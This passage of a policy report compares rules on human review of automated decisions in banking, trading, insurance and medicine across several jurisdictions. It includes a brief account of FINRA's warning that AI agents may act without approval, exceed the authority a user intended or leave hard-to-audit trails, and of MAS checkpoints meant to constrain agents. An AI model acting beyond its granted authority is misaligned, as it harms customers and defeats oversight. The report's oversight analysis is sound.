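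The bank has to follow those instructions and choose its overseers. It might authorise experienced loan officers to override scores without a manager's permission, and give a separate analyst the power to suspend the system. Separating the two jobs helps because, as Baum and Laux warn, people who help to run a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. They recommend an independent overseer at another level who looks at overall patterns.

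The bank has several other duties:

- It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must keep the system's logs, normally for at least six months, as part of the records that financial law already requires.
- It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, even if the system only assists an officer.
- It must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, though it can refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap.

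The Act also treats banks as meeting its duty to monitor a high-risk system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still assign competent overseers.

Suppose a software update makes the system treat salaries paid from foreign bank accounts as missing income. The refusal rate for cross-border workers rises from 20 to 45 per cent within a week. An officer reviewing one of these files may find the payslip and override the score, or may accept that the applicant earns too little. The analyst, who sees all the results together, has a better chance of recognising a fault. If the bank has reason to think the system is discriminating, it must suspend it and inform the vendor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. The vendor must then correct the system.

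The vendor may struggle to do so if its product runs on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical system for screening job applicants. They found that the vendor may not get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the deployer. The Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, but a vendor may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

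The division of duties changes if the bank buys only a score. In the Commission's examples, a credit agency that runs a scoring system and passes the results to lenders is the deployer, much as SCHUFA was the decision-maker under the GDPR. The agency must assign the people who oversee the system, but the bank has the payslips that would reveal a mistake, and it may not count as a deployer.

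## Finance: a firm that answers for the result

The EU AI Act divides oversight of a credit-scoring system between the company that develops it and the organisation that uses it. Financial regulators usually hold the financial firm responsible for what happens to its customers, whether an employee, a model or an outside supplier produced the decision. They mostly let the firm choose its controls, and ask for human review only where a mistake would be serious.

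The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long declined to write rules specifically for AI. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that a lender cannot excuse a breach of existing rules by arguing that its model is too complex to explain or that a supplier built it. A discriminatory result can break those rules even if it was unintended. The FCA also expects a senior manager to be clearly responsible for AI under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes individual executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. A clerk's approval of every case is therefore a poor defence if the lender's software treats customers unfairly.

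Firms told the Bank of England (2026) at roundtables that they supported this kind of regulation, which sets principles and outcomes instead of detailed procedures and so leaves most of the choices to them. Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms have also found it difficult to work out what the general rules mean for new uses of AI. To address this, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice that help firms apply the existing rules. Latham & Watkins advises firms to be ready with evidence of how they apply them.

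### United States: experts who challenge the model

The main US text for banks is the model risk guidance of April 2026, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same text with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and at the same time withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

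The human review in SR 26-2 is "effective challenge", which the agencies define as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who can bring about changes. The experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Suppose a bank builds a model that judges self-employed applicants by their income over the last three months. An expert notices that a builder who earns little every winter will appear to have a low income if he applies in February. If she has no influence at the bank, it may ignore her memo about the problem. She may not even write the memo if she reports to the manager whose bonus depends on launching the model. Her challenge is effective only if the bank would delay or change the model when her objection is sound.

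SR 11-7 also relied on effective challenge, but put more emphasis on validation by people who neither developed nor used the model. In the 2026 version, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies give more weight to how rigorous the review is than to how the department that carries it out is structured. They still warn about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and the people who validate them. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, data and performance, even if the vendor withholds the code.

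The amount of work depends on how much the model matters. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial because it affects few decisions and serves no important purpose, the bank only has to keep track of it. A credit model that covers a large loan portfolio warrants much more rigorous treatment, but even that doesn't involve looking at individual applications.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover a chatbot that summarises an applicant's bank statements for a loan officer. They expect banks to set controls for such tools through their general risk management. In the UK, by contrast, the Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how its existing expectations on model risk apply to generative AI, including the prompts that people give it.

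The US agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties, so it would not by itself give a bank guidance on controlling the chatbot.

Supervisors do not criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, so effective challenge is more a description of good practice than a requirement for every bank. Stockbrokers face firmer requirements from FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law, whether or not the firm uses AI.

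Rule 3110 requires a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role, to review the firm's securities transactions, though the firm may concentrate on the riskier ones. Firms must also review correspondence with customers and record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action they took over a significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", which is more explicit than most AI rules about what a reviewer must do.

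Another FINRA rule, 2210, generally requires a principal to approve marketing material for retail investors before the firm uses it. The rule predates AI drafting tools but still applies when such a tool drafts a newsletter for 5,000 customers. A chatbot's replies to individual customers will often count as correspondence, which the firm may review afterwards. A firm could therefore send thousands of different AI-written messages with less prior review than one newsletter.

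FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions. FINRA warned that agents may act without a person validating and approving what they do, exceed the authority the user intended, or leave a trail that is difficult to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. The report creates no new duties, but a firm that lets an agent place orders must still be able to show that its supervision is reasonably designed.

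### Where regulators ask for a person

In April, APRA (2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds in Australia, wrote to all the firms it regulates after examining AI at a group of large firms. Some of that group were already trialling or introducing AI in loan processing and insurance claims triage. APRA's minimum expectations include "human involvement for high-risk decisions and accountability".

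APRA does not define a high-risk decision or specify whether the person must act before the decision takes effect. A bank could reasonably treat refusing a mortgage as high-risk and sending a late-payment reminder as low-risk. Freezing an account over suspected fraud would be harder to classify, because the freeze may last only a few hours but leave the customer unable to buy food.

Most of the letter concerns how a firm is organised. APRA expects an inventory of AI tools, clear ownership of each tool from design to retirement, and a credible fallback where AI supports critical operations. Although the letter is guidance, APRA warns that it will take "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. Australian banks therefore have a better reason to follow their regulator's expectations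 than US banks have to follow SR 26-2.

Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, gives a fuller account of how human review should vary with risk. Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) starts from the principle that firms "remain accountable for outcomes". It describes human oversight ranging from occasional checks of low-risk outputs to "mandatory human approval before action is taken".

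One of the JFSC's examples is a tool that checks new customers' documents for signs of money laundering. The firm tests it on cases with known warning signs, sends higher-risk customers to a suitably skilled person and records when staff override it. Another example is a lending model that seems to treat comparable applicants differently. The JFSC suggests testing the results for fairness, examining the model's inputs and training data, and making sure customers can challenge decisions. It does not suggest that someone approve every loan, probably because a reviewer could not see the pattern in a single file.

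The JFSC's method for judging risk has a weakness, however. Firms are to consider the scale of the decisions, whether they can be reversed, and "the strength of human checks". A tool that does not determine important outcomes "without meaningful human review" may count as medium impact. A lender could use this to justify lighter controls on a poor model by pointing to reviewers who almost never disagree with it. The lender ought to test its reviewers before it counts their review as reducing the risk.

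Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, unlike SR 26-2, cover all forms of AI. The board and senior management must provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities, and the institution is accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

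Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027, the effective date given in news reports, but have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering life-cycle controls and capabilities.

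In its November 2025 draft, MAS listed human oversight among the life-cycle controls that firms were to apply in proportion to risk, alongside testing, monitoring and fairness, Fintech News Singapore reported. If the final version keeps human oversight among these controls, banks have until October 2028 to put it in place. MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses how risky an institution is.

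Singapore is developing automated checks for AI agents. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that MAS published in July with banks and technology firms. The paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended action before the agent carries it out, to keep the action within set limits. MAS explained that agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight.

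An agent with a limit of S$50,000, for instance, might pay an invoice for S$20,000 by itself but hold a payment of S$80,000 for an employee to review. The employee would not review a fraudulent invoice for S$20,000, so the result depends heavily on whoever chose the limits. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS has not committed to making the framework mandatory and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

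### European Union: a borrower's right and a trader's switch

The EU has gone further for consumer loans by giving borrowers a right to human intervention under Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

The right in Article 18 exists whenever an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can:

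- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- express their own point of view; and
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

This right is broader than the one under Article 22 of the GDPR. Applicants can use it because software helped with the assessment, even if a loan officer genuinely weighed the credit score against their payslips. A lender therefore cannot avoid this review by having a person review the application earlier.

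The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer. A directive binds lenders through national law, so the details may differ between countries, and borrowers may struggle to enforce the right where a country is late in passing its law. The AI Act's separate duties for credit scoring do not start until December 2027.

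Trading algorithms need a different arrangement, because an algorithm may send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. Technical rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, have required people on the loop since 2018. The trader in charge and a separate risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time, and the firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

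The firm must also have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Automatic limits block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. A strategy also shuts down automatically after it repeats a set number of times, and it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

These rules are much more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires a way to halt a system but does not specify how quickly anyone must learn of a fault. They would not transfer easily to lending, because although cancelling open orders can prevent a trading error from growing, stopping a credit model does not help the people it has already refused.

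### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan in December 2026. The bank's own statistical model refuses her because her credit report contains an unpaid debt belonging to someone with the same name. No employee looks at the application before she receives the refusal.

| | United States | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software alone refuse her? | Yes | Only under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes |
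| Can she get reasons? | Yes, under federal law | Yes, under the GDPR and consumer credit law | MAS encourages the bank to give them |
| Can she insist that a person reconsider? | No general federal right | Yes | No right under the MAS guidelines |

In the United States, even if the bank followed SR 26-2 perfectly, the debt would still be in her file. Federal credit law is more useful to her because it normally requires the bank to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and either give the main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

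Because the bank relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy, find the debt and dispute it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. Once the agency corrects the report, she can apply again, but the bank does not have to reconsider its refusal.

In the EU, she can go directly to the bank with proof that the debt is not hers and ask for a review of the decision. An employee could then approve the loan before the credit agency has corrected its records. But an employee who just reruns the model on the same credit report will get the same refusal. The employee has to read her proof and be able to set the report aside.

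Singapore's new guidelines have not yet taken effect. Once they do, MAS will be able to ask the bank who is accountable for the model and how it controls the risks. But the guidelines set out what the regulator expects of banks, and the borrower will not be able to enforce them. In 2018, MAS published voluntary principles that encourage firms to explain AI-driven decisions on request, offer customers a way to have them reviewed, and take account of verified information that customers supply. If her bank follows these principles, she may get much the same review as a borrower in the EU.

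She has to act in all three places, and she might give up and borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. A review before the refusal would have spared her the effort only if the reviewer had noticed the mistake. A loan officer reading the report would see an unpaid debt and have little reason to doubt it unless the address or date of birth did not match hers.

### The dispute over checking individual outputs

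Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI.

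In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had already told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down. Members of the Bank's AI consortium also noted that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agentic AI. Firms have an interest in employing fewer reviewers, but MAS, which does not, made a similar point about the speed of agents.

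Arithmetic supports the officials' view when volumes are high. If an AI agent screens two million payments a month and a person spends one minute on each, the reviews take more than 33,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of over 200 people. One minute may not be enough to find a problem. Unlike those reviewers, someone responsible for the whole process can replace a faulty data source, narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off.

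Responsibility for the process also makes it harder for executives to blame a junior employee who approved the wrong output. It fits how the FCA expects work to change. The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, predicts that by 2030 people will have moved from performing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to the law firm TLT. This forecast is about work and does not show that customers will be as well protected.

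Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for EU banks, want more human review. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that when banks use AI for credit assessments, "these results should be checked with humans". She wants checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

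The timing of a review affects which errors it can catch. Suppose one system reads an applicant's income from a payslip, another calculates what she can afford and a third drafts the refusal. If the first system misreads €3,200 as €2,300, the person who approves the draft sees a plausible income and a correct calculation. An employee who compares the first system's figure with the payslip can catch the error in seconds.

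The EBA's officials want different treatment for different tasks. Alain Otaegui, an EBA policy expert, accepts a high degree of automation in fraud detection and customer identity checks, as long as banks keep "some minimum level of human on the loop". These are interview remarks, not EBA rules, but they suggest that the officials disagree with the Bank of England's executives mainly about decisions such as whether to grant credit.

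Someone can be responsible for a process without understanding it. APRA found that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI, and that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. If firms stopped reviewing individual outputs now, they would often depend on people who cannot yet oversee the process properly.

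Judging a lending process by its results is also difficult because the bank sees only some of them. It learns that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it never learns that an applicant it wrongly refused would have repaid. Comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes, an important part of validation under SR 26-2, therefore works worst for the applicants the model has harmed.

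The argument from volume is also much weaker for loans than for payments. Suppose a bank refuses 2,000 personal loans a month, and ten of those refusals are based on somebody else's debts. A manager watching the overall refusal rate would almost certainly miss an error affecting half of one per cent of refusals. Having staff spend 15 minutes reading each refused application would take 500 hours a month, or three to four full-time jobs. A bank of that size can afford this, but the reviewers would still need a way to tell whose debts they were looking at.

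Banks can combine the two approaches. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June list human in the loop, adversarial testing and auditable records as features that help make generative AI explainable and transparent. In the lending example, each reviewer would see only about three of the ten mistaken refusals, and might think they were bad luck. A manager responsible for the whole process could look at all ten, notice that they all relied on reports from the same credit agency, and stop using that agency's reports until it fixed the fault.

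## Healthcare: a clinician who judges independently

Health rules more often than financial ones require a licensed professional to make an independent judgement. Financial regulators mostly let a bank choose its own controls and hold it responsible for the result. Doctors and therapists owe duties directly to their patients and can lose their licences for neglecting those duties, so a doctor's signature on a decision is supposed to mean that a qualified person thought about it.

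A doctor can read the software's recommendation first and still judge independently if she can see the basis for it, knows enough to disagree and is free to do so. Few health rules ensure all three conditions. Some cover how companies design their software, while others cover who may refuse to pay for treatment or who must check an AI-generated note.

### Advice that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, but not how doctors practise. Whether it can regulate a program that advises doctors depends on a statute, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

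- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
- it supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition; and
- its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

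The fourth condition concerns what the software is for, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it does not turn the program into a device, though she may be committing malpractice. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the test is whether the reviewer really influenced the decision.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the four conditions. The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth by describing, in plain language, the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the company developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. The FDA wants the most relevant information first, because a doctor can miss the important line in a long explanation.

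Suppose a program recommends a blood pressure drug and shows that it relied on a kidney test from two years ago. A doctor who knows that the patient has since been in hospital can order a new test. If the program showed only the drug's name and a confidence score of 94 per cent, she would have no evidence to check.

The condition is hardest to meet when time is short. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. At a March briefing, in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explained that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information.

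In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program, but it treats the program as a device if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Similarly, software that recommends a course of care for back pain can fall outside the device rules if the pain is chronic, but not if it follows an accident.

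Companies may still sell software for emergencies, but they must meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include giving the FDA evidence that the software is safe and effective. The law therefore relies more on review of the system when a doctor has no time to check each output.

The FDA does not define "time-critical" decisions by a number of hours, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that the term could cover many health care settings. Time pressure also depends on the workplace. A program for managing diabetes is not meant for emergencies, but a family doctor with ten minutes per patient may have less time to examine the program's reasoning than a hospital team discussing a cancer case.

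The January guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific instruction to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is software that names one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The company first judges that no other antibiotic is appropriate, and a doctor who disagrees has to think of the alternative herself.

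### Devices that work without a clinician

The FDA has also authorised software whose results no clinician needs to interpret. The best-known is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the agency authorised in 2018 to look for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

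The company tested the software at ten primary care sites before the FDA authorised it. Specialists at a separate centre assessed the same patients' eyes without using the software. The software detected 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those who did not.

The software missed about one in eight of the patients it was supposed to find. The FDA accepted a known error rate on one narrow question that had two possible answers, and a specialist was available to everyone the software referred. A doctor in the clinic could add little by checking the photographs, because few family doctors are trained to read them.

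Software that advises patients or their carers also counts as a device, however well it explains its recommendations, because the four conditions only cover advice to professionals.

### Who may refuse to pay for care

Insurance rules deal with a different kind of output. A health insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment it considers medically unnecessary, and patients who cannot pay themselves may go without it.

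Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to consider each patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is necessary. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional must review the decision. The reviewer needs expertise appropriate to the treatment but need not share the treating doctor's specialty.

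The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, explained in February 2024 how these rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions, but it must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances rather than on a larger data set. For example, if software predicts that patients with a broken hip need 16 days in a nursing home, the plan cannot end someone's care on day 17 because of that prediction alone. CMS later proposed a separate rule on plans' use of AI but left it out of the final regulations in April 2025.

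Several states have passed laws of their own, starting with California's SB 1120.

| State | Applies from | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; insurers must report whether they used AI in refusals |
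| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each such refusal and use independent medical judgement |

California's law also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. Nebraska's wording is much weaker, because an insurer could argue that AI was not the "sole" basis for a refusal if an employee glanced at the decision. Most of these laws restrict only unfavourable decisions, so insurers can still automate approvals. State laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage or self-funded employer health plans, so many Americans do not benefit from them.

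Medicare itself began using AI to screen some requests in January 2026. In the WISeR pilot, which CMS plans to run in six states until the end of 2031, technology companies check whether treatments such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations meet Medicare's conditions for payment. The pilot excludes emergency care. Software may help with the assessment, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet those conditions.

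CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care. It adjusts these payments for the quality of their work, and doctors can resubmit refused requests. Even so, the clinician who reviews requests works for a company that can earn more if she refuses more of them, so she may lack independence from her employer even if she is fully qualified.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

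In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors then signed the refusals for mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign 50 of them.

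Cigna disputed the report, describing PxDx as simple sorting technology that did not use AI. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment. The refusals therefore did not directly prevent care, although they could leave patients with the bill.

Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. Their plans provided for a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, but he found it plausible that signing batches of automated refusals violated those terms.

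State laws would differ in how they treat a system like PxDx. In Nebraska, an insurer might argue that the law does not apply because the system is not AI. California's law covers any algorithm or software tool and requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which a clinician cannot do in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's requirement does not depend on the technology, so an insurer there would not avoid it by calling its system sorting software.

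The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of deceased Medicare Advantage patients sued, alleging that the company used these estimates to override doctors and end payment too early. The news site STAT had reported that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

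Their complaint does not depend on how long anyone spent on a case. If STAT's report is right, an employee could read the whole file, conclude that a patient needed another week, and still have a strong reason not to approve it.

The complaint alleges an error rate of 90 per cent, based on how often patients won appeals against refusals. But it also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. Because so few patients appeal, most mistakes are never discovered.

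In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. As in the Cigna case, the patients' surviving claims rely on the insurer's own description of who would decide, not on a law about AI.

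### Generated notes and AI therapy

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. A mistake in the draft can affect later treatment because the next doctor may rely on the record.

Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations only if they review all records created with AI. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients they are using AI. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. Because the review duty appears in a provision about diagnosis, it is less clear whether it covers software that only takes notes.

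Since January 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. They can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

In England, the main text is guidance on AI note-taking that NHS England, which runs the health service, published in April 2025. NHS England expects clinicians to check and correct the output before acting on it or adding it to the record. According to the guidance, producing a transcript that a qualified user can easily verify is unlikely to make a product a medical device, but using generative AI to summarise the consultation probably does. Like the FDA, NHS England asks for more evidence about a product when its output is harder for the user to check.

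A doctor checking a summary usually has only her memory to compare it with. If the software writes that a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug when he said 15, she may notice because the dose looks odd. If it leaves out his remark about chest pain on the stairs, the note will still read well. She is more likely to remember the remark straight after the appointment than at six in the evening with 25 notes to approve. Neither Texas's law nor the English guidance sets a deadline for this review in minutes or hours.

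Illinois has stricter rules for mental health care. A law signed in August 2025 lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes, which require the client's written consent if sessions are recorded. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect their emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

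Illinois therefore accepts human review for a document but not for a conversation. A therapist can correct a treatment plan before the client sees it, but could hardly approve every sentence of a live conversation, and reading the transcript the next morning would be too late for a client in crisis. The law does not cover self-help materials and peer support, so people in Illinois may still confide in a general-purpose chatbot without a therapist.

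### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether review can start strict and become lighter later. Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal laws do not ordinarily allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

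The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares this with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor and may not handle controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

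The agreement divides review into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Phase one is the only phase in which doctors review renewals before the pharmacy receives them. In phase two, they can catch a mistake only after the pharmacy has the prescription, though perhaps before the patient has taken many pills. By phase three, no doctor will review most patients' renewals, although patients and pharmacists can still ask for a doctor's review.

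Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gave a different threshold for phase one, 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes. If 250 patients requested them evenly, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug before phase one ended. Under Axios' threshold, they would check 2,250 prescriptions, including 250 for drugs that prevent blood clots.

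The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and promised that the company would have to demonstrate safety in each phase before starting the next.

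That answers the board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that designs like this one make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but its review plan sets no minimum results for moving to the next phase.

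The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it. Patients keep their right to sue, but TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, criticised the pilot for leaving unclear who is accountable for errors. Doctronic has since updated its terms to clarify liability, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board.

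Early results were encouraging but limited. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) puts agreement at 97 per cent after a second review.

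At those rates, 250 requests would produce 180 recommendations to renew. Doctors would initially disagree with about 16 of them, and with about five after the second review. The State of Utah described the risks in such disagreements as generally mild and the system as overcautious.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months in. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. The original agreement lasted 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more, which the pilot needed to continue beyond October 2026.

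### What evidence could end review

The case for ending review is stronger for renewals than for most medical decisions. Doctronic argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that patients who run out of medicine can come to harm. The fair comparison for AI renewals is therefore ordinary practice, including late renewals, rather than a doctor who carefully reconsiders each prescription.

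Doctors' agreement with the AI is useful evidence only if the doctors decide independently. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept it out of automation bias, which would inflate the agreement rate. The evidence would be more convincing if doctors whom Doctronic does not pay assessed the same patients without seeing the AI's recommendations. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

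In Utah, the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which may be the most informative result there. It suggests that some of the disagreements reflect ordinary differences of opinion. But doctors and software can all make the same mistake if they have the same incomplete information. If a patient forgets to mention that her kidneys are failing, the doctors and the AI may all approve renewing a drug that is no longer safe for her.

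The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The state later listed stronger requirements on records among its changes to the pilot. Access to records could help the patient with failing kidneys more than having a second doctor read the same answers.

Detecting rare harms requires far more patients. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 120 in 10,000 renewals, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. (Dividing three by the number of patients gives this estimate.) If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper limit would fall to 0.24 per cent, or 24 in 10,000.

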